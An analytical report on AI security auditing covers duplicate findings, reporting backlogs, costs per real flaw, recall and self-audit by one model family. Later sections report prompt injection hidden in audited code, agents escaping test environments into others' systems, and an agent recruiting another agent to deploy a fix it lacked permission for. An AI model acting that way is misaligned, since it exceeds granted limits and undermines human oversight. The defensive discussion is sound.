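| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the main search system | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | 12,057 |
| Pool after another system's findings were added | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
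| Removed as misdirected or low-risk | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineers | 7,245 |

Duplicates made up 39% of the pool. The second search system contributed only 1,784 findings, so overlap between the two systems can explain at most that many duplicates. The rest, at least 3,658, must have repeated other findings from the main system or matched tickets that Cloudflare's staff had already opened.

The 39% also understates how often the agents repeated themselves, because the main system had merged some duplicates before its findings entered the pool. The 58% of raw candidates that survived validation does not measure precision, because the other 8,742 included duplicates, findings that a person still had to reproduce, and findings that Cloudflare sent elsewhere, as well as findings that the validator rejected. Cloudflare also does not say how many of the final 7,245 its engineers accepted.

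A single pass produces fewer repeats. In Cloudflare's example of a typical repository with about 30,000 lines of code, about 100 raw candidates become 80 distinct bugs, a reduction of 20%. Over the system's lifetime, the reduction is about 65%. Repeated searching probably explains part of the difference. If each run finds any given flaw with probability $q$, independently of other runs, then after $k$ runs the share of reports that are duplicates is about

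$$1 - \frac{1-(1-q)^k}{kq}$$

With $q$ at 50%, duplicates make up 25% of the reports after two runs, 42% after three and 80% after ten. An operator who repeats a search to find more flaws can therefore expect a growing share of duplicates. A high share can mean that the search was thorough, or that the agents keep returning to the same easy flaws.

### Anthropic's correction

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic lowered three totals on its dashboard after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings. The totals covered all reports to maintainers, reports sent directly without outside review, and reports that maintainers had acknowledged. Anthropic also stopped counting some findings that it had withdrawn.

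The notice doesn't give the size of the reductions. In the dashboard's public ledger, Anthropic labels a finding "duplicate" only if it matches another of Anthropic's own findings. It marks a finding that repeats a known issue as withdrawn.

The acknowledged total fell, so maintainers must have answered at least some reports that were repeats or that Anthropic later withdrew. The total for reports sent after a firm's review did not fall, which suggests that most of the repeats were among the reports sent directly, though new reviewed reports could have offset a decrease.

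### A backlog that grew

Agents are producing candidates much faster than Anthropic can report them. The May figures come from Anthropic's first dashboard totals and Garrity's analysis of them, and the November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard.

| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after a firm's review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
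| Not reported | 21,423 | 32,879 |

Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace then. Since May, the number reported has grown by about 21 a day and the number of candidates by about 91. At that rate, reporting the 32,879 unreported candidates would take more than four years, even if the agents found no more.

This is only a rough indication of the work remaining. Many candidates will turn out to be false, trivial or duplicates, so Anthropic will never report them. The later reporting rate is also slightly too low, because the November correction removed some reports from the total. But someone still has to decide which candidates to discard, and Anthropic calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step.

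A confirmed flaw may still have to wait to be reported. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but Anthropic counted only 1,862 as reported after the firms' review. Some of the other 4,147 may be duplicates or withdrawn findings, but Anthropic says many are real bugs that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

### What a low patch count shows

Of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, Anthropic knew of patches for 629. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for a low count: many reports were still recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the people who write patches were already overloaded.

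The first reason now explains less of the delay in patching older reports. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by late May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports, 967 flaws, or 61%, would have had no known patch more than five months later. If a quarter of the early reports were duplicates, the share without a known patch would still be about half. Unannounced patches could reduce it further, but recent reports don't account for all of the delay.

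Reports can be correct even when few of them have led to patches, because maintainers may accept that a flaw is real but postpone fixing it if it is minor or hard to reach. Anthropic reported in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that had already been patched, so it understates the typical wait if many serious bugs remain open.

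A patch also doesn't prove that the report mattered. Maintainers fix ordinary bugs too, and Garrity found several cases where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. Anthropic's definition now requires the patch to come after the report. Even then, someone else's report could have prompted the patch, and users remain exposed until they install it.

In other programmes, larger shares of reports have led to fixes. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Microsoft team's work with an AI system code-named MDASH.

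| Programme | Reports | Known or merged fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits, 70 open-source projects | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Microsoft, Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% |

The reports differ in age, severity and how they were selected, so the shares can't be used to rank the programmes. Trail of Bits includes reports that maintainers closed during triage. It lists another 1,357 under "reported + confirmed", but that number is the total minus the merged and pending fixes, so it can't be a count of confirmed flaws.

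The number of reports per project doesn't explain the order either. Trail of Bits sent about 29 per project, almost four times as many as Anthropic. Trail of Bits also offered fixes for most of the bugs on its public list, which may have helped. GitHub also calls for fixes in the title of *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026).

Companies can often fix their own code faster than volunteers can fix open-source projects. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks, largely because they didn't have to go through coordinated disclosure. But paid staff can become overloaded too. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, ProPublica, 2026) reports that Mythos found flaws in Microsoft's products faster than the company could fix them. The model had identified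 hundreds, many of them critical, in more than a dozen products, including the AI assistant Copilot. Many remained unpatched after what the article calls a "mad dash" to fix them.

### What a search costs

Li and colleagues measured search costs in their test of 24 general-purpose projects. The highest was $1,248 for a single project, for the specialised tool RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model. RepoAudit's average was $173, or $85 with GPT-5.4. General coding agents were much cheaper:

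| Agent | Average cost per project | Cost per warning | Real warnings | Cost per real warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | $5.38 | $2.93 | 35 of 44 | $3.69 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | $9.67 | $1.77 | 28 of 131 | $8.29 |

The last column divides each agent's total cost by the number of its warnings that were real according to the researchers' labels. Claude Code cost less per warning but more than twice as much per real warning. These figures exclude the cost of checking the warnings. Each search covered only one kind of flaw, so a full audit would probably cost several times as much.

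LLMDFA, another specialised tool, cost an average of $62 per project with its original model and took about 33 hours, yet all of its warnings were false. Codex took about 15 minutes on average and Claude Code about 13.

Cloudflare gives running times but no prices. A search of its typical 30,000-line repository takes three to four hours, and the longest run on any repository took just over 14 hours. Hunting for flaws uses almost all the computing budget, and each return pass over thinly covered areas uses about half as much computing as the first hunt. This is why Cloudflare runs its large scans periodically and not on every code change.

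In the same example, agents search the repository in an afternoon. Removing duplicates and judging the findings then takes up to three hours, and drafting patches for 80 bugs takes almost seven. The whole automated process takes about 14 hours. People then review the patches, and the ten or so most urgent bugs take five days to fix in production, while the rest take 15 to 20.

### The cost of one distinct real flaw

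The cost of an audit per distinct real flaw is

$$\frac{S + Nt}{Np(1-d)} = \frac{S/N + t}{p(1-d)}$$

where $S$ is the cost of the search, $N$ the number of candidates, $t$ the cost of checking one candidate, $p$ the precision, and $d$ the share of real reports that are duplicates. The second form shows that the price of the search matters only in proportion to the number of candidates it produces. If checking a candidate costs $200, then reducing the search cost from $5 to $1 per candidate saves very little.

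According to Splunk's *AI scales bug bounty reports, product knowledge scales triage*, a person needed two or three hours to reach a proposed verdict on a bounty report, and five or six if the report was complex.

In an example with assumed numbers, a search costs $1,000 and produces 200 candidates. An engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two hours on each, so $t$ is $200. Half of the candidates are real, and 39% of the real ones are duplicates, the same share as in Cloudflare's pool. The audit finds $200 \times 0.5 \times 0.61 = 61$ distinct real flaws for $41,000, or $672 each.

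| Change to the example | Total cost | Distinct real flaws | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $41,000 | 61 | $672 |
| Search costs ten times as much | $50,000 | 61 | $820 |
| Checking takes half as long | $21,000 | 61 | $344 |
| Software removes duplicates before the check | $25,400 | 61 | $416 |
| Precision is 11% | $41,000 | 13 | $3,055 |

The fourth row assumes that false candidates repeat one another as often as real ones do, and that removing them costs nothing. The last row uses the share of OSS Scanner reports that curl accepted as vulnerabilities. If ordinary bugs also counted as real, the precision of those reports would be 91% and the cost per flaw would be $369. For the same reports, a lab that wants to fix every defect would therefore pay about an eighth as much per useful finding as one that cares only about vulnerabilities.

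A more expensive search could be worth the money if it raised precision. In the example, a $10,000 search that produced the same number of candidates but raised precision from 50% to 75% would reduce the cost per flaw from $672 to $546.

Stenberg quotes a more extreme example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The estimate assumes that someone checks every finding at the same speed, but a team would probably stop early or start with the most severe findings.

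AI can also reduce the cost of checking. An engineer at Splunk built a tool that was up to 20 times faster than manual triage in the engineer's own tests. If the tool cut $t$ from $200 to $10 in the example, the cost per flaw would fall to about $49, and the price of the search would start to matter. The real saving would be smaller because a person still reviews each verdict. A faster check that rejects real flaws would also make the audit look cheaper than it is.

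As agents stop inventing flaws, precision rises, but the average report may take longer to check. A maintainer can fairly quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist. Stenberg finds that better reports take longer, from hours to days each, because someone has to understand a genuine defect before deciding whether it is a vulnerability.

The formula leaves out repair, which adds $r$ to the result if fixing a flaw costs $r$ on average. Stenberg says that, at least for curl, a fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. The formula also weights trivial and severe flaws equally and assigns no cost to flaws the audit missed.

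### Who pays for the checking

In open source, the finder usually pays for the search, but maintainers do much of the checking, so finders have little reason to be selective, especially when there is a reward. Codex's search cost about $3 per warning. At that rate, an assumed bounty of $500 would cover the search even if a programme accepted only one report in 170 and maintainers had to deal with the other 169.

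Several bounty programmes changed their rules in 2026. Curl ended its bounty on 1 February after a flood of fabricated reports. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026), such reports also overwhelmed the platform Bugcrowd and the file-sharing software Nextcloud, and some organisations suspended their programmes.

The change most relevant to AI software is the Apache Software Foundation's decision to stop accepting reports through huntr, the bounty platform that supplied some of the disclosed flaws in Dong and colleagues' survey of AI infrastructure. In *huntr.com discontinued*, the foundation, which supports many open-source projects, explains that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most reports it receives now involve a language model, but it found those from huntr especially careless. It told huntr about the decision and received no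 response. Researchers can still use the foundation's own channel, which pays no bounty and asks them to compare a report with the project's security model first.

Stenberg says that after curl ended its rewards, reports returned in large numbers and with much higher quality, though many still describe ordinary bugs. He lists more than two dozen other projects that are also overloaded with reports, including Python, the Linux kernel and the version-control system git. None of the major AI frameworks is on the list, but most of them depend on Python and run on Linux.

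Low-quality AI submissions seem to hit large projects hardest, according to a Linux Foundation survey reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). The maintainers of those projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

Sending every project the same kind of report at the same pace will suit some maintainers badly. Some asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches. Others asked for findings that no outside firm had checked, presumably because they preferred to see them early and do the sorting themselves.

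vLLM's maintainers have a formal process for this work. According to vLLM's *Vulnerability Management*, a dedicated team triages each private report, works with the reporter on a fix, drafts the advisory and coordinates the release. The labels on Trail of Bits' vLLM findings run to at least 151. Some of those numbers may never have become reports, but one outside audit could clearly occupy such a team for a long time.

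Valsorda thinks maintainers no longer owe outside reporters special treatment. Anyone can now run a model over the code, and sorting through a stranger's reports is about as much work as sorting through a model's output. Valsorda suggests that projects run the analysis themselves in their routine automated tests. The same people would then run the search and check its results, so they would have a reason to stop a search that produces more candidates than they can review.

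## How far an AI lab can rely on AI auditors

A lab that has AI agents audit its own software can use the results as a list of extra flaws to fix or as evidence that the system is secure. If the lab only wants more flaws to fix, missed flaws matter little, because fixing any real flaw is a gain. But whether the audit is good evidence of security depends almost entirely on what the agents missed.

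### How high recall would have to be

Suppose a system contains $k$ flaws and an audit finds each one with probability $r$, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

$$1 - r^k$$

A recall of 80% is a good result in tests on known flaws. But if the software has ten flaws, an audit with that recall has an 89% chance of missing at least one, and it misses two on average.

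| Recall | 1 flaw | 10 flaws | 50 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

To be 95% sure that none of the ten remain, a lab would need an auditor with a recall of about 99.5%. To show that an auditor is this good, the lab would have to plant almost 600 flaws that are as hard to find as the real ones, and the auditor would have to find them all.

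Real misses aren't independent, which can raise or lower the chance of missing at least one flaw. If some flaws are harder to find than others, that chance goes up slightly. For example, if an audit finds each of five flaws 98% of the time and each of five others 62% of the time, its average recall is still 80%, but it has a 92% chance of missing at least one.

When an agent's misses cluster, an audit is more likely to find every flaw than when misses are independent, but an audit that fails leaves many more flaws in place. Misses can cluster because an agent that never opens a module misses every flaw in it, and an agent that misunderstands a permission rule may miss every place where the code breaks that rule. In the extreme case, an audit with 80% recall on ten flaws has an 80% chance of finding all of them and a 20% chance of finding none. The average number missed is two, whether or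 not misses cluster.

A second audit helps if it misses different flaws from the first. Two independent audits with 80% recall together find 96% of flaws, which lowers the chance of missing at least one of ten flaws to 34%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they together find only 88%, and the chance of missing at least one is 72%.

A second run of the same model is probably far from an independent check. In 300 repeated scans with identical code and prompts, Snyk found that about 85% of the known flaws a model reported appeared in every run. Nearly half of the other findings, which nobody had verified, appeared in only one run out of five. A repeat run therefore mostly returns the same known flaws, plus new unverified findings. Snyk sells rule-based analysis, so it has an interest in showing that models are inconsistent.

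### What the labs have published about their own code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA do not appear to have published the recall of AI audits on their own infrastructure. OpenAI has published a figure that resembles precision, but it is unclear how the company calculated it.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's models to search hundreds of its systems for security flaws. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% of findings in running software. After the reproduction step, the false positive rate was 0.81%.

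OpenAI doesn't say how many findings there were, whether the 19.5% still includes duplicates, or who decided that a validated finding was false. Out of every 1,000 findings, about 195 would have passed the test. If 0.81% of those were false, there would be one or two false findings among them. If the figure means that 0.81% of all false findings passed the test, there could be six or seven. The validated list looks good on either reading, but the other 805 findings are a problem because they could include false reports, harmless defects, and real flaws in software that the agents couldn't get to run.

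OpenAI's one recall figure comes from a benchmark. According to *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent now known as Codex Security found 92% of known and planted flaws in a set of "golden" repositories. It had also run for months on OpenAI's internal code, where it "surfaced meaningful vulnerabilities", but the company gives no count. Even if the agent had a 92% chance of finding each flaw in internal code, independently of the others, an audit of a system with ten flaws would miss at least one 57% of the time.

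OpenAI's *Codex Security* gives more detail about what the agent found internally. The findings included a server-side request forgery and a critical authentication flaw that crossed the boundary between customers, and the security team patched these and many others within hours. This is good evidence for the first use. The announcement also reports that false positive rates fell by more than half during the beta test, which could mean a drop from 80% to below 40% or from 10% to below 5%.

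OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports much larger numbers for Codex Security, mostly from outside users. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had classified over 500,000 more as fixed. A finding can disappear from the code without having been a real flaw, so these totals don't measure precision. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for other organisations, suggests tracking coverage, the quality of findings, handoffs, verified fixes and cost, but not estimating how many flaws the agents miss.

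Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and it also reviews code. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. This is the closest any of the four comes to a recall figure for its own code, but it is rough. Clinton doesn't say how many of the incidents involved security. The bugs had already got past the checks of the time, so they are probably harder to catch than most. On the other hand, it is easy to overestimate what a reviewer would have noticed once the bug is known.

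Anthropic also tests new review agents by trying to get malicious changes past them. These tests would measure the share of planted flaws the agents catch, but Clinton doesn't give the results. An older Anthropic post, *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, says that automated review had caught vulnerabilities in the company's own code, but it doesn't give a rate either.

Google sells CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws, tries to exploit them in a sandbox and writes patches. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* says that Google tested it across its own production environments, but reports no results. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) credits the exploit step with "eliminating false positives", but reproducing a behaviour does not show that it is a flaw, because it may be intended. Big Sleep, an earlier Google agent, is best known for finding flaws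 in open-source software such as the database SQLite.

NVIDIA uses a language-model tool in its own development to check software packages for vulnerabilities, and an analyst decides what to do about the results. The description of the tool includes no accuracy figures. Outsiders still find flaws in NVIDIA's products, and the company credits them with more than twenty that have 2026 identifiers. These flaws don't show that the tool missed anything, because there is no evidence that NVIDIA had run it on those products.

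### Audits by other organisations

Several organisations outside the AI labs have described audits of their own or their clients' code. They give more detail than the labs about who checked the findings, but they don't report precision or recall either.

*Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels) describes how Okta, which makes login software, searched hundreds of repositories for security flaws with GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview and Mythos Preview. Okta ran four pipelines with both models and accepted that this would produce duplicates and probably more false positives. Different sequences of steps tended to find different kinds of flaw, which suggests that any one pipeline would have missed some kinds.

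At Okta, only people triaged findings that might deserve a CVE. For the rest, agents gave a first verdict and people checked it. The models regularly overrated severity, for example by assuming that code was open to the internet when it wasn't. Triage, reproduction and reporting took the company's engineers many weeks. In Okta's account, Guillardoy and Nickels don't say how many findings there were or how many were real, so the account is useful for its methods but is little help in predicting another company's results.

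Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, has used its own AI agents to scan tens of millions of lines of code over ten months. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that the agents found more than 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days, during an investigation into stolen code repositories. Consultants try to reproduce every finding the agents confirm and discard any they can't, so this total is stronger evidence than most of its size.

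The system has also produced tens of thousands of findings, and 12 of the flaws it found have received CVEs. These numbers can't be used to calculate the system's precision, because Mandiant doesn't say how many findings the consultants rejected, and flaws in a client's private code would not normally receive a CVE. Mandiant grades the system on deliberately vulnerable code written in-house, to keep models from recalling published flaws, but Help Net Security's report includes no scores.

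The UK government ran weekly hackathons in which staff from nine organisations used AI models to search government code for security flaws. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. The code was public and had been checked extensively before publication, so the results may not carry over to private code. The centre plans to include closed-source systems in the next phase.

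It is also unclear how many of the 407 were new, real flaws. One team checked every line by hand and dealt with the false positives, but the centre doesn't describe a common standard for all nine organisations. Existing safeguards already covered some of the weaknesses. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, writes that the government patched hundreds of vulnerabilities, but the centre says only that departments fixed all the critical ones and prioritised those they judged exploitable.

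The centre concluded that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's swarm experiment, where one model found six times as many candidates as another in the same setup. The centre compared models near the frontier and relied heavily on its experts, which may have narrowed the differences.

Audits of private code can also produce very firm results if the flaws are easy to demonstrate. In Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop*, a model searched two of the company's own Windows drivers. Netskope counted a flaw only if the model reached it from a valid entry point and crashed the driver three times from a clean start. Nine memory flaws met that standard. This crash test wouldn't work for missing permission checks.

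#### An audit of an AI research platform

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to a lab's situation, because it audited the platform it uses for its own AI research. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which AISI ran on a test copy of the platform without real data. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and compared three methods: a model that read the private source code, an agent that probed the running system, and a security researcher who directed a model step by step.

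Having the model read the code produced the most reports of high or critical severity, but also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the issues were less serious than the model claimed or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and some were already handled elsewhere in the code. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time.

The other two methods found a serious misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' data and workloads. Exploiting it took five separate steps, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the path for less than £150 in fees. AISI doesn't give totals for any method, so we can't tell how much each one missed. But a lab that had only read the code might well have put in more effort and still not found its most serious problem.

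### Weaknesses outside the code

Even an AI auditor that found every flaw in a lab's source code would leave the lab open to attacks that don't depend on one. A thief with a valid password can log in normally, and an employee who has permission to copy a model's weights can steal them without exploiting a flaw.

Misconfiguration often doesn't show up in the code either. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol to assess a personal website of simple fixed pages. In about 15 minutes it reported 13 issues, including settings that let others forge email from the site's address and an unencrypted connection between two hosting services. Brockman thought many were probably harmless on their own. There was hardly any code to audit, and the agent could find these problems only because it looked at how the site was set up.

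Hardware flaws are another limit on what AI auditors can find by reading code. The Hacker News describes GPUBreach, a research attack that begins with errors in a graphics processor's memory and then uses bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the machine. A code audit might find the driver bugs, but it wouldn't find the weakness in the memory chips.

Exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way into the networks Mandiant investigated last year, according to *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026). Once inside, attackers consistently took advantage of missing basic controls to extend their access. A lab that fixed every reported code flaw but neglected its passwords and service accounts would be harder to break into, but an attacker who got in could still extend their access easily.

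### When one model family writes, audits and judges

An AI lab is likely to use its own models to write code, search it for security flaws and judge the findings. This could make an auditor much worse on the lab's code than on a benchmark.

A model presumably avoids or corrects the flaws it recognises while it writes. Those that remain are more often ones it doesn't recognise, and an auditor from the same family may not recognise them either. Suppose that author and auditor each overlook a share $q$ of flaws, and that their misses have a correlation of $\rho$. The auditor then misses a flaw that the author left behind with probability

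$$q + \rho(1-q)$$

If the auditor's miss rate $q$ is 20% and the misses are independent, the auditor finds 80% of the remaining flaws. With a correlation of 0.5, it finds only 40%, though it would still find 80% of the flaws in code that somebody else wrote. The 0.5 is an assumption, because nobody seems to have published the real correlation for security flaws.

Anthropic has several agents review each change, each with a narrow task. Clinton says these agents do not share biases and blind spots, but describes no test of this. Giving agents separate tasks probably helps them catch flaws they would otherwise miss through inattention. It helps much less if every agent has the same mistaken idea of what a library function does. If another copy of the model then judges the findings, it may share that mistake and reject a correct report.

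The company has other checks that don't depend on Claude's judgement. It runs rule-based analysers and tests fixed requirements, for example that one user can never read another's data. These tests are especially useful against blind spots that models share, because a test fails whether or not any model understands why. People also review a sample of automated approvals, with more weight on risky changes, and some codebases always need human approval.

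Another developer's model would be a more independent auditor, but a lab may not want to show its code and unfixed flaws to a competitor. Czarniak recommends contracts under which a model provider keeps no data. A lab could also run an open-weight model on its own machines. Echo's comparison suggests that a cheaper model from another family can be worth including in an audit even if it finds fewer flaws overall.

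### Attacks on the auditor

The code being audited can contain an attack on the AI auditor. Czarniak warns that comments or third-party packages may hide instructions that tell an agent to ignore vulnerabilities or leak secrets from its environment. Czarniak therefore recommends treating a codebase as untrusted input, even for an internal scan. This is a realistic concern for an AI lab because AI infrastructure typically includes a lot of outside code.

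Benchmark recall on ordinary code measures how often an agent finds accidental flaws, which limits what it can show about deliberate ones. Somebody who plants a flaw can choose a kind that agents tend to miss and add text that steers them away from it. For example, an audit might find 80% of accidental flaws and almost none of the deliberate ones.

The auditing software can have flaws as well. SecurityWeek reports that a flaw in how Codex handled repository data let an attacker run commands in the agent's container and take its access tokens. OpenAI fixed it after the security company BeyondTrust reported it in December 2025. Contestants at Pwn2Own also broke into coding agents. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that took effect when a user opened a malicious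 folder. An auditor is a valuable target because it can read the source code and may hold a list of unfixed flaws.

An agent can also exceed its limits without an outside attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that agents left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026). An auditor needs strong containment because it often runs attacks to see whether they succeed. Czarniak recommends isolated containers with few privileges, and short-lived credentials that work only for the repository under review.

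Limiting an AI auditor's own permissions isn't enough if it can persuade other agents to use theirs on its behalf. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that could diagnose faults but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. Human review stopped the change.

### How much to leave to the agents

One reason for a lab to rely heavily on AI auditors is that attackers can use similar tools. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a lab searches its code with a frontier model today, it has roughly that long before anyone can run an equally capable open-weight model against that code, though attackers with access to a frontier model don't have to wait.

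AI auditing is useful only if the lab fixes the flaws it finds before attackers catch up. Cloudflare fixes bugs in its own code well within that time, but many flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects have gone much longer without a known patch. A lab could therefore secure its own code in time and still be exposed through the open-source software it depends on.

An attacker who uses a model similar to the auditor's will tend to find and miss the same flaws as the audit. Even if the audit finds only a modest share of all the flaws, fixing those can therefore remove a larger share of the flaws that this attacker would have used. This advantage shrinks when attackers get a better model or combine several, so the lab has to repeat the audit as models improve.

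Human review also has limits. Clinton says that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that security bugs regularly got past human reviewers before the increase. An auditor with 50% recall is a big improvement if the realistic alternative is code that nobody reads closely. Model fees are also low, at less than £1,000 for AISI's whole exercise, though its engineers' time surely cost far more.

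Brockman argues for starting assessments immediately, but doesn't suggest that a lab rely on them alone. OpenAI is designing its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. This is sensible because a single missed flaw then does limited damage. It works less well if the same model checks every control and makes the same mistake each time.

The main argument for caution is that AI audits can create false confidence. Czarniak argues that a team busy filtering out false positives can forget about the flaws the audit missed, and that an agent may miss an unfamiliar kind of flaw without giving any warning. For a lab, one such miss can do permanent harm, since nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. Czarniak would keep conventional scanners for routine coverage and reserve intensive agent audits for important code, preferably where a test gives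 a clear answer.

In practice, the two positions differ mainly in which decisions they leave to people. In the table below, the middle column is based on practices OpenAI and Anthropic have published, and the last column is based on Mandiant's practice and advice.

| Decision | Heavier reliance on agents | More caution |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can do | Agents draft the threat model, and people can edit it | A person approves the threat model before the search starts |
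| Whether a finding is real | Agents close narrowly defined false positives | A person reproduces every finding that the agents confirm |
| Whether to merge a fix | People review consequential changes | A person reviews every change |
| Whether a design is safe | Teams approve their own low-risk projects | People review the architecture before and after construction |

The first three rows are mainly about finding and fixing flaws, where a mistake usually wastes time or leaves a known problem open a little longer. The last row uses a model's verdict as assurance. Clinton says that Anthropic lets a team approve its own project if Claude rates the launch as low-risk. Claude bases this rating on the design and related internal documents, not on a code audit. If the rating is wrong, the project may launch without a security engineer having looked at its design.

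A lab could measure that risk by having engineers review a random sample of the low-risk ratings. If they checked 300 and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes would probably be below 1%. People should still decide whether that rate is acceptable, which depends on what those projects can access.
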